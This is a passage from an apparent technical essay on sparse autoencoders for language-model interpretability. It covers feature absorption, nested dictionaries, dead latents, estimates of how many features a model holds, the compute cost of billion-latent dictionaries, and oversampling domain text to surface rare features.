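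Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. This tradeoff may be worthwhile for rare concepts, since the user wants the specific latent. It looks worse for someone monitoring a broad concept such as deception, because the broad latent is most likely to fail to fire on cases distinctive enough to have their own latents. A dictionary with a billion alive latents would have many of these specific latents.

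### Nested dictionaries

One response is to train several dictionaries inside one another. Shi and colleagues list this among the newer designs, which require reconstruction at several dictionary widths. The usual name is Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls. If x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, the error term becomes a sum over a few chosen sizes:

$$\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,N\}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{(m)}\|^2$$

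The first m₁ latents must therefore reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own, which discourages absorption. Suppose the S latent belongs to the innermost dictionary and the "short" latent doesn't. If the S latent fires on "short", the inner reconstruction is (1, 0) and its squared error is 1. If it stays off, the inner reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. At λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the penalty by about 0.06 but increase the error by 1, so training keeps the S latent on.

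The protection against absorption depends on the general latent coming early in the order and the specific one late. This order has to emerge during training. Common features tend to come first because an early latent contributes to every reconstruction in the sum. Nesting adds no protection against absorption between two latents in the same layer.

*HiPACE* reports that Matryoshka designs performed best at moderate L0 on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. It adds that such tests score latents one prompt or one feature at a time, while absorption changes a whole family of related latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that toy-model studies generally find that ordinary, flat SAEs learn the right directions under favourable conditions, but fail by absorption and splitting when features form a hierarchy.

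One drawback of nesting is that the inner dictionaries are narrow, which makes them susceptible to hedging. In tests by Choi and colleagues at 16x on the image model CLIP, classifiers that used the five most informative latents scored 0.46 with a Matryoshka SAE and 0.55 with a plain L1 SAE. On two small language models, the two designs scored within 0.02 of each other. Nesting keeps the general latents intact while the later ones specialise, but it does not by itself add latents for rare features.

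### Whether the same latents come back

If larger dictionaries only added to smaller ones, a latent found at one size should appear again at the next. AIZI checked this for the safety-related latents Anthropic had published and found that 7 of the 22 listed for the 1-million-latent SAE were also listed for the 34-million-latent SAE. A reply pointed out that the published lists were not exhaustive, so 7 is a minimum. The lists don't show whether each of the other 15 latents disappeared, split, or remained in the larger SAE without being listed again.

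Retraining at the same size with a different seed gives a cleaner test, because a latent that reflects something in the model should appear whatever the starting weights. The 2025 comparison of seeds had already found that wider dictionaries on Pythia-160M overlapped less between seeds. In 2026, Choi and colleagues trained seven kinds of dictionary at 4x, 8x and 16x expansion on two image models and two small language models, with three seeds each. They counted a latent as consistent if its average similarity to its matches in the other two runs was above 0.7.

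For most existing SAE designs, the number of consistent latents grew slowly with width or levelled off, especially on images. On CLIP, an L1 SAE with 12,288 latents had about 4,000 consistent ones, so the other two thirds depended noticeably on the seed. In artificial data with known true directions, consistency correlated strongly (0.90) with how well a dictionary had recovered those directions, though it doesn't prove that a latent is real.

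The levelling off may be caused by the training method rather than by the model running out of features. Choi and colleagues' method calculates the best activations for each vector separately, whereas an ordinary SAE estimates them in one pass through the encoder. It produced about 9,000 consistent latents on CLIP at the same dictionary size.

Many of the added latents were splits of latents in the smaller dictionary. A golden retriever latent at 4x had six related latents at 16x, for things like fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. L1 and TopK SAEs kept an almost identical retriever latent at both sizes. The larger dictionaries in this comparison also had four times as many active latents, so width was not the only change.

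The number of latents a topic receives can vary by chance between training runs. Choi and colleagues grouped the latents of their CLIP dictionaries into clusters of similar directions and compared the cluster sizes between runs. The rank correlation was 0.95 for their method and only 0.22 for a Matryoshka SAE. If Sonnet's SAEs vary as much as the Matryoshka SAE, a second run might have produced five or twenty San Francisco latents.

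*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with a different method. It scored dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B by how well individual latents detect known concepts and how selectively those latents change the model's output. As dictionaries grew from 16,000 to 524,000 latents, existing designs, including Matryoshka, largely stopped improving, while the paper's own method continued to improve.

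Ordinary training provably learns a direction more slowly the less often its feature is present. One method rescales the updates so that training learns rare and common features at the same rate, at least near the solution. If that works on real rare concepts, better training would remove part of the apparent need for more latents.

The test doesn't cover concepts as rare as Anthropic's, though. The largest dictionary tested detected concepts as well as Gemma Scope's after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Gemma Scope's. A one-in-a-billion concept would probably not occur in 6 million tokens.

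### When most of the extra latents go unused

Additional latents may also represent nothing. In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion model that turns text prompts into images. They generated many pictures of a monster from the same prompt and calculated how the model's internal representation of the word "monster" would have to change to turn one picture into another. They trained SAEs on 50,000 of these changes, with 32 latents active at a time.

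| Dictionary size | Latents in use | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

When the dictionary grew 32-fold, the number of latents in use grew about sixfold, roughly as the square root of dictionary size. Skierś and colleagues concluded that the extra capacity was mostly wasted and used a 1x dictionary for their main experiments. This is consistent with the LessWrong commenter's view, but the setting favours small dictionaries because all the data concern one concept and the largest SAE had more latents than there were training examples.

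Sonnet's alive latents grew about elevenfold over the same 32-fold range of sizes, on far more varied data. Even those counts overstate what a dictionary has learned if some alive latents are duplicates or accidents. Shi and colleagues note that the number of active latents measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and that matching those latents to features in the model takes further tests.

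### The error that growth does not remove

If a dictionary's remaining error came only from features it had no room for, adding latents should eventually remove it. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. The first doubling cut the error by 18% and the last by 5%. The largest SAE may have been undertrained, since all eight were trained on the same 300 million tokens, but a long tail of rarer features would also produce diminishing returns.

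In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also found a limit. The formula they fitted to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs has one term that shrinks as the dictionary grows and another that depends only on K, the number of active latents. For a given K, the second term sets a floor on the error, however many latents are added. They suggest that part of the activation vector may be close to noise, with little structure for latents to learn. The floor is an extrapolation, though, and a very slow decline in error would look much the same over the dictionary sizes they trained.

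In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict an SAE's error vector from the original activation vector, and could account for about half of the error. Features that the SAE hasn't learned would show up in this predictable half, since they are directions in the activation vector. The other half contained fewer such features and shrank little as dictionaries widened at a fixed L0. Some of the unpredictable half may be error that the SAE's encoder adds, rather than features it misses.

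They also found that larger SAEs do poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. Missing rare concepts can't be the main reason, because an SAE that gained a latent for a concept would improve on the passages that mention it. But rare concepts barely affect average error. An SAE that failed completely on every mention of a one-in-a-billion concept would have an average error only a few billionths higher than one that had learned it.

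## How many features a model may hold and what learning them would cost

Average error barely reflects the rarest features, so we can't use it to work out how many a dictionary is missing. People have instead estimated the total number of features from a model's size, from how much it can memorise and from the knowledge it seems to contain. These estimates range from under 10 million to trillions.

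### Estimates from size and memory

Three estimates come from the same LessWrong discussion as the objection to thousandfold expansions. All three assume Claude 3 Sonnet is about the size of Llama-70B, with 70 billion parameters and activation vectors of about 8,200 numbers.

| Features | Reasoning | Model parameters per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 70 billion parameters divided by the vector length | about 8,200 |
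| 67 million | The square of the vector length | about 1,000 |
| 500 million | 6 billion memorised bits, at 12 bits per feature | 140 |

The lowest estimate assumes that an SAE needs about as many parameters as the model it explains. Each latent has both an encoder and a decoder weight vector, so counting both would halve the estimate to 4.3 million latents. It isn't clear why the SAE and the model should be the same size.

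The estimate of 67 million rests on theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can know grows with the square of its width, D. In later work, Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions needed just to represent features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Computing with features requires more, because a layer's roughly D² weights are too few to specify a separate computation for many more than D² features. Shi and colleagues cite a limit of order D²/log D. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction that handles circuits about D^1.5 wide. With D at 8,192, the two formulas give about 7 million and 740,000, but both leave out constant factors, so neither rules out 67 million.

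The number of features a model can represent depends heavily on how many are active at once. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), roughly e^(D/2k) features can be recovered when k are active in a vector of width D. At D = 8,192 and k = 50, that is about 10³⁵, which is effectively no limit. At k = 300 it is only 850,000, but the formula assumes that D is much larger than k log k, which is questionable at that k. The vector's width therefore doesn't give a usable ceiling.

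The estimate of 500 million features looks low if it is meant as a limit on memory. At 12 bits each, those features would take up six billion bits, which is less than 0.1 bits per parameter in a model with 70 billion parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on GPT-style models of several sizes that memorised random data. At that rate, the 70-billion-parameter model could hold 252 billion bits, enough for 21 billion features.

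Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter from synthetic facts, which would mean 12 billion features. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a test with random labels, or roughly 5 billion features. These are all upper limits, which a model trained on real text may not reach. A memorised fact also doesn't have to be a feature, since the model could store the capital of Peru in the weights that connect Peru to Lima without having a direction for the fact itself.

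The commenter who proposed 500 million didn't expect SAEs to work at that level of sparsity and considered the figure mostly irrelevant. Another commenter agreed, but thought that anyone hoping to find every feature by scaling up would still need far more latents than people were used to.

### The "dark matter" argument

Chris Olah of Anthropic used San Francisco to estimate how many features Claude might hold. By his count, Anthropic's largest SAE had found 13 million features, including ones for some of the city's neighbourhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops there and about which streets intersect. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or at least 1.3 billion.

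He called these features a kind of dark matter. They might make up the vast majority of what a model represents but be too rare to find unless dictionary learning becomes far more efficient. He thought there might also be large numbers of features that each recall a memorised passage.

Multiplying by a hundred is the weak step, because it applies only to latents with that much detail beneath them. If 1% of the 13 million were like neighbourhoods, and each had a hundred undiscovered features below it, the total would only double. Reaching 1.3 billion would require a hundred such features under nearly every latent, or other large families of rare features. People are a plausible family, since Olah notes that Claude can say who he is, although the SAEs were nowhere near having a latent for him. But as with the London boroughs, this doesn't prove that the model has a single direction for him.

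The largest figure is in OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which suggests that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may take "billions or trillions of features" but doesn't derive the number. OpenAI had evidence that 16 million latents weren't enough to reproduce GPT-4's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activation vectors with their SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, so a score on that measure can be almost perfect when a lot is missing. But some of the drop in performance may come from the error floor described earlier, and the drop can't be converted into a count of missing features.

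Templeton and colleagues did not estimate how many features Sonnet has. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding them all, and they weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about it.

I think a billion features is a reasonable dictionary size to plan for, given Anthropic's frequency rule, but it isn't a measurement of how many features a model contains.

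### Why latents die

Much of a large dictionary can go unused. In the Sonnet SAEs, the share of dead latents rose with size, from about 2% to 35% and then 65%. The largest SAE had 29 million more latents than the middle one, but only about 9 million more alive ones.

A latent dies when the encoder's sum for it is negative on every token. ReLU then always outputs zero, and a small change to the weights leaves the output at zero. The gradient for the latent's weights is therefore zero, so training doesn't change them.

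Anthropic suggested in February 2024 that the L1 penalty pushes many latents into this state. A new latent points in a roughly random direction and barely improves the reconstruction. Whenever it fires, the penalty pushes its activation down, and it may stop firing before it has learned a useful direction. In the very wide SAEs of *Towards Monosemanticity*, most latents fired extremely rarely, had no obvious meaning, and had decoder directions that looked random.

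Other latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the encoder's sum into two parts. If **μ** is the average activation vector, then

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

The first part is the same on every token and the second varies. When a few entries of the vector are large on every token, the first part dominates. A latent whose weights point away from **μ** then never fires, whatever the text. The relevant quantity is γ, the length of **μ** divided by the typical size of the variation around it. For a test on 100,000 vectors, the expected share of latents that ReLU keeps at zero is

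$$P(\text{dead})=\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 this is about one latent in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it is 39%. A TopK SAE loses more, because a latent can have a positive sum and still never rank among the K highest.

First subtracting **μ** from every vector removes this cause. It reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to near zero on another protein model, ESM3. On ESM3, the corrected SAE also found more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many latents, so keeping latents alive can help more than adding them.

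This probably doesn't explain Sonnet's dead latents. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model they tried, using much smaller dictionaries. Gao and colleagues began with a bias that roughly centres the data, but up to 90% of the latents in a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 were still dead when they took no other precautions.

### Keeping latents alive

Gao and colleagues found that two changes did the most to prevent dead latents. They initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder vector, and they added a loss term called AuxK. At each step, AuxK takes a few hundred latents that seem dead and trains them to reconstruct whatever the rest of the dictionary missed, which adds about 10% to the compute. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, leaving about 15 million alive. That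 is more than in Anthropic's SAE of twice the size.

Anthropic reported its own fixes in January 2025. One is a small penalty on latents that don't fire, which gives them a training signal. Another sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each vector, whatever the dictionary size. In a dictionary of a billion latents, each would initially fire on about one vector in 100,000.

Similar methods work on text embeddings. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an AuxK-style loss cut the share of dead latents in a 9,216-latent SAE from 29% to 0.4% with 64 latents active at a time. Without that loss, doubling the number of active latents to 128 cut the share to 14%.

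So a death rate of 65% isn't inevitable, and its implied total of nearly three billion latents to get a billion alive ones is too high. At OpenAI's rate of 7%, the total would be 1.08 billion, though nobody has shown that the rate stays that low beyond 16 million latents.

### Telling a rare latent from a dead one

As noted earlier, the ten-million-token test would count most one-in-a-billion latents as dead. If a latent fires on a share f of tokens, independently, its chance of firing at least once in T tokens is

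$$1-(1-f)^T\approx 1-e^{-fT}$$

| Latent fires once in | Chance of firing in a test of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | over 99.99% |
| 10 million tokens | 63% |
| 100 million tokens | 10% |
| 1 billion tokens | 1% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing a latent that fires once in a billion tokens, the test would need 3 billion tokens.

The same problem might have affected Sonnet's figures. Suppose that all 34 million latents in the largest SAE worked, and that the nth most active fired on one token in n. The test would still have counted 47% of them as dead. But latents tend to fire on more tokens than those that name their concept. If every latent fired proportionally more often, so that an average of 300 fired on each token, the rarest would fire once in 2 million tokens and the test would almost never miss it. Some of the 65% counted as dead could be working latents that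 fire rarely, but the published numbers are not enough to determine how many.

A longer test could show that a seemingly dead latent fires occasionally, but not that it detects a rare feature. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark, some latents counted as dead did fire now and then. These latents can't have been faithful detectors of rare features, because even the rarest true feature had a base frequency of one in 2,000. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the SAEs had settled into poor solutions. To show that a rarely firing latent works, researchers have to look at what it fires on.

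Methods for reviving dead latents can also interfere with rare ones. AuxK typically treats a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. A latent for a one-in-a-billion feature would count as dead about 99% of the time, and AuxK could keep retraining it on unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues note that one in 10 million is "in some sense the minimum density" in their SAEs, although the small weight on AuxK may allow lower rates. Anyone training a billion latents could lengthen the window to several billion tokens, but AuxK would then take that long to start reviving latents that really are dead.

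### What a billion latents would cost

Let N be one billion and D be 8,192. The encoder and decoder each have N × D weights, so the SAE has about 16 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 33 terabytes, not counting the extra values that training keeps for each parameter.

The training data must also contain each rare feature often enough for the SAE to learn it, but nobody knows how often that is. If it took 1,000 occurrences, for example, a feature found once in a billion tokens would need a trillion tokens of text. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent, so 1,000 is at least not an extravagant assumption.

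Each training step involves six multiplications the size of the encoder or decoder, and each of these takes 2ND operations per token. Since k sightings of the rarest feature take about kN tokens, as explained earlier, the total is

$$12ND\times kN=12kDN^2$$

Training a sparse autoencoder with a billion latents for a single layer would take about 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵, about a fifth as many.

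| Latents | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 34 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 0.006 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 9.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 9.8 × 10²⁷ | 490 |
| 1 trillion | 1 quadrillion | 9.8 × 10³¹ | 4.9 million |

The computation needed for training grows with the square of N. A dictionary ten times larger needs ten times as much computation per token, and it needs ten times as many tokens to reach features that are ten times rarer. If 100 sightings were enough, every computation estimate in the table would fall by a factor of ten.

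Training a dictionary of a billion latents would take a lot of compute, but no more than companies now use to train a model. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training a trillion latents with this method would be infeasible.

Templeton and colleagues expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, which they said "won't be tenable". The parameter counts support this. The billion-latent SAE has about 230 times as many parameters as a 70-billion-parameter model, so training it takes about 230 times as much compute per token. Covering every layer would multiply that further.

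### Whether the data must grow as fast as the dictionary

Measured scaling laws suggest that training requirements grow more slowly. In Anthropic's experiments, loss fell as a power law in compute, and the best use of more compute was to increase the number of latents somewhat faster than the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder to convergence on GPT-4 activations grew only as N^0.65, where N is the number of latents. At that rate, going from 16 million latents to a billion, 62 times as many, would take 15 times as much data.

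But Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue, because the number of tokens on which each latent gets a training signal would approach zero. Both results also concern the loss, which hardly changes when an SAE misses a very rare feature. An SAE could therefore converge by this standard before training on enough examples of some rare features to learn them. I think the square is the safer assumption for rare concepts.

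The loss itself also improves slowly. Gao and colleagues fitted their normalised error as

$$L(C)=0.09+0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. Halving the second term takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Even an SAE that used as much compute as GPT-4 would have an error of about 0.15 if the formula held that far, and the experiments behind it used far less.

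### Cheaper designs

The first way to reduce computation works with existing kinds of SAE. Only a few latents are active on each token, so most of the six multiplications can leave out the inactive ones. Only the encoder's first pass has to check every latent. Gao and colleagues estimate that this could, in theory, reduce computation by up to a factor of six. The full reduction would bring the billion-latent run down to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly fewer than GPT-4's training used.

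To reduce the encoder's compute as well, Templeton and colleagues suggested a mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only part of the network. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) built one in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. A small router sends each activation vector to one of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and only that expert runs. On GPT-2, this design often matched a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute.

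With the dictionary size fixed at 24,576 latents, using 128 experts cut the operations per vector by a factor of up to 128. The error was higher than a TopK SAE's and about the same as an ordinary ReLU SAE's. Duplication caused part of the increase over TopK. Between 5% and 10% of latents had a near-copy in the dictionary, compared with none in the TopK SAEs, because experts that handle different texts may each need a latent for the same feature.

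*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result. At equal compute, a Switch SAE with 24,576 latents in 32 experts failed to beat a TopK SAE with 768, a 1x dictionary for GPT-2. The results may differ because very narrow experts are poor SAEs. Each expert in Xu and colleagues' Switch SAE had only 768 latents, while Mudide and colleagues gave each expert 24,576 in their equal-compute comparison.

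Xu and colleagues' own version applies several experts to each vector and keeps the most active latents among them. It also amplifies the differences between the latents' encoder weights within each expert. They report 24% lower error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. This test, too, used GPT-2, with 24,576 latents, about 40,000 times fewer than a billion.

If the full 128-fold reduction carried over and combined with the sixfold one, the billion-latent run would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of GPT-4's training. Producing the activation vectors, by running a trillion tokens through the first half of a 70-billion-parameter model's layers, would take another 7 × 10²², or about a third of the combined total.

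Routing would not reduce the 16 trillion parameters or the trillion tokens, and it could increase the amount of data needed. If the 1,000 mentions of a rare concept were spread evenly over ten experts, each expert would train on only 100 of them. That may not happen often, since a good router should send similar texts to the same expert, but neither paper tested concepts nearly this rare.

Templeton and colleagues also hoped SAEs could learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using the language model's gradients to identify which directions matter to its output. For a concept chosen in advance, an experimenter can reduce the data needed more directly by collecting text that mentions it.

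## Finding chosen rare features by changing the training data

The LessWrong commenter also argued that an SAE learns whatever is frequent in its training data, so a user who wants a rare feature should train on text where that feature is common. The commenter's chess SAE, whose latents all concerned chess, is weak evidence for this, because an SAE trained only on chess could hardly learn anything else. A reply to the comment proposed a better test: training SAEs on different ratios of English and Arabic until a latent for Arabic appeared. Several groups have since run similar experiments.

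### The arithmetic of a mixture

Adding extra text on a chosen topic is called oversampling. Suppose specialised text makes up a share m of the SAE's training tokens. If a concept has frequency s in the specialised text and g in everything else, its frequency in the mixture is

$$f = ms + (1-m)g$$

A concept might appear once in a billion tokens of general text but once in a thousand tokens of specialised text. If the specialised text is 0.1% of the training mixture, f is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. By Anthropic's rule, the SAE then needs about a million alive latents, instead of the billion it would need if trained on general text alone.

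| Specialised text in the mixture | Frequency of the concept | Alive latents needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | once in 1 billion tokens | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | once in 10 million | 10 million |
| 0.1% | once in 1 million | 1 million |
| 1% | once in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | once in 10,000 | 10,000 |

The 0.1% mixture reduces the data needed by just as much. It takes a billion tokens instead of a trillion to provide the 1,000 occurrences assumed earlier, and only a million of the billion are specialised.

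All of this assumes that the SAE's training data, not Sonnet's, set the threshold in Anthropic's experiment. Templeton and colleagues could not establish this, and if the assumption is wrong, oversampling might not help.

### Changing the data at a fixed width

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. One SAE's training text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other's from conversations with chatbots. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and about 75% on the other's.

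Kissane and colleagues then looked for one direction, the average difference between the model's activation vectors on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Earlier work had linked this direction to whether the model refuses. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate it better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. So the Pile SAE still captured some of the direction, but none of its latents was close to it. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for any of the SAE's 32,768 latents to represent them, but they did not count how often such instructions appear.

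Kissane and colleagues made another comparison that bears on the confound in Anthropic's data. They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version before chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this feature, then, the SAE's training data mattered more than the model's chat training, as the mixture calculation requires. But the base model's pretraining data may have included many conversations, so the result doesn't cover concepts that were rare in the model's own training data.

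There was also only one SAE per dataset, so some of the gap could come from the random seed. However, these SAEs used an L1 penalty, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that SAEs with an L1 penalty vary less between seeds than TopK SAEs do.

Anthropic tried oversampling on Sonnet and reported the result informally in September 2024. Its 34-million-latent SAE had few latents specific to a hazardous topic in biology, and the most relevant ones covered dangerous or illegal goods more broadly. After the researchers added synthetic text on the topic to the training mixture, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts were specific to it. The report describes two of the new latents but gives no coverage rate, such as the share of a list of concepts that gained a latent. It also doesn't compare dictionary sizes, so it doesn't establish that making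 a concept a thousand times more frequent in the training data lets a dictionary a thousand times smaller capture it.

Adding relevant text to the training data does not always help. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind wanted latents that would detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Fine-tuning Gemma Scope's SAEs on chat data improved them, and retraining from scratch on chat data worked about as well. But adding the prompts used to train their detectors, repeated various numbers of times, made no significant difference. If rarity were the only obstacle, adding these prompts should have helped. One explanation is that repeated prompts supply no new activation vectors. Another, which Smith and colleagues raise, is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

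### Choosing the text and favouring its rare parts

A user who wants a rare feature usually doesn't have a large corpus about it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use a small seed of relevant text to search general text of the kind used to train language models. They then fine-tune an existing SAE on the retrieved text and call the result a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder.

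For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from research papers, and the search expanded it to 13.9 million tokens of web text. The SAE, on the small model Gemma-2b, kept its 16,384 latents throughout. Muhamed and colleagues compared ways of selecting the text by how well Gemma predicted physics text when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. Dense retrieval, which compares vectors that summarise whole passages, worked better than BM25, a standard method based on shared words. Re-ranking the results by how similarly each passage and the seed would change the SAE's weights helped slightly more. Fine-tuning on unselected web text worked worst.

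They also checked coverage of rare words. For each latent, they listed the ten tokens whose probability it raises most, then counted how many tokens from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The SAE trained on retrieved text covered a much higher share of the rare tokens than the one trained on unselected text. The measure is indirect, since a latent can promote a word without detecting the concept in the input, but both SAEs had the same dictionary size.

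Even in specialised text, some concepts are much rarer than others, and a loss averaged over tokens still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried tilted empirical risk minimisation, which replaces the average with

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}=\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{\,t\,\mathcal L_j}\right)$$

Here ℒⱼ is the ordinary loss on token j, B is the number of tokens in the batch, and t is the tilt. When t is near 0, the tilted loss is close to the average loss, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 999 tokens each have a loss of 0.1 and one token, which mentions a rare concept, has a loss of 10. Halving the loss on that token lowers the average by only 0.005, but at t = 1 it lowers the tilted loss by 2.9.

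In a test on a tiny model trained on children's stories, the tilt reduced the error on rare tokens, slightly raised the average error, and produced latents that fire more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues consider these latents better for detecting rare concepts but worse for controlling them precisely. The tilt gives more weight to tokens with a high loss, whatever the reason, so noisy tokens get as much weight as those that mention something rare.

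Their main practical test used the ordinary loss. They started with a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses using only examples of male professors and female nurses, so it relied on gender. They removed the latents most responsible for that reliance, then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier handled worst. They trained the specialised SAEs on 8 million tokens of text, retrieved using only five biographies as the seed.

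| Dictionary size | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| 4,096 | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| 32,768, classifier retrained afterwards | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| 4,096, classifier retrained afterwards | 57.1% | 88.5% |

Without retraining, specialised SAEs with an eighth of the latents slightly outperformed the full-sized general ones. But the small general SAEs were a weak baseline, because Muhamed and colleagues made them by keeping only the first 4,096 latents of the large ones. Gender and profession are also not rare. The experiment supports the commenter's claim that the right data can substitute for width, but not for features anywhere near as rare as one in a billion.

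### Dictionaries for a single field

Another option is to train the SAE only on text from the chosen domain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general SAEs of the same width. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the ear, while the Gemma Scope examples included latents for "often" and for "a" and "an".

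A linear map could also predict less of the medical SAEs' remaining error, which suggests that they had missed fewer features. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. Their evidence doesn't show this, because the rarest features have little effect on variance in medical text, just as in general text. Their widest dictionary had about a million latents and fewer than 50 training tokens per latent, compared with about 2,500 for OpenAI's largest SAE.

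The width of an SAE still has to be chosen when the training data are narrow. *Med-SegLens* (2026) trained SAEs with expansion factors of 8x, 16x and 32x on a model that outlines structures in medical images. The smallest had broader, less interpretable latents, and the largest had more splitting and many more dead latents, so the researchers chose 16x. In a comment under their post, Kissane and colleagues guessed that very narrow data would make splitting worse, because an SAE with few concepts to learn can use its spare latents for niche combinations of them.

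### What the extra text takes from everything else

Latents used for the chosen topic are not available for others. As a simple model of this loss, suppose that the nth most common feature has a frequency of 1/n in both general and specialised text, and that the two share no features. If a dictionary learns the most frequent features of the mixture, the share of its latents used for specialised features equals the share of specialised text. With a million latents and 0.1% specialised text, that is 1,000 latents, and general coverage hardly changes. At 90%, the share of biology text in the training data for one of Anthropic's later dictionaries, only a tenth of the latents would remain for everything else, and the rarest general feature learned would be ten times as common as with no specialised text. Features that both kinds of text share would reduce the loss.

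Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared fine-tuning a whole SAE on a new domain with freezing the SAE and training 1,024 extra latents. In their own method, the extra latents learn to reconstruct only the error the frozen SAE leaves. The figures are shares of variance explained, with United Nations debates as the new domain.

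| Method | UN debates | General web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 0.850 | 0.515 |
| Extra latents trained on the remaining error | 0.774 | 0.719 |
| Extra latents with random starting directions | 0.774 | 0.716 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result on the debates but made the SAE much worse on general text. Adding either kind of extra latents avoided this damage, so freezing the old latents seems to matter more than how the new ones are trained. The extra latents gave larger gains on Russian than on the debates, raising variance explained from 0.455 to 0.725.

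This approach needs a lot of text. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens per domain. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the new latents fired where they shouldn't and reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. For a rare concept, 100 million tokens of relevant text may not exist unless a language model generates them.

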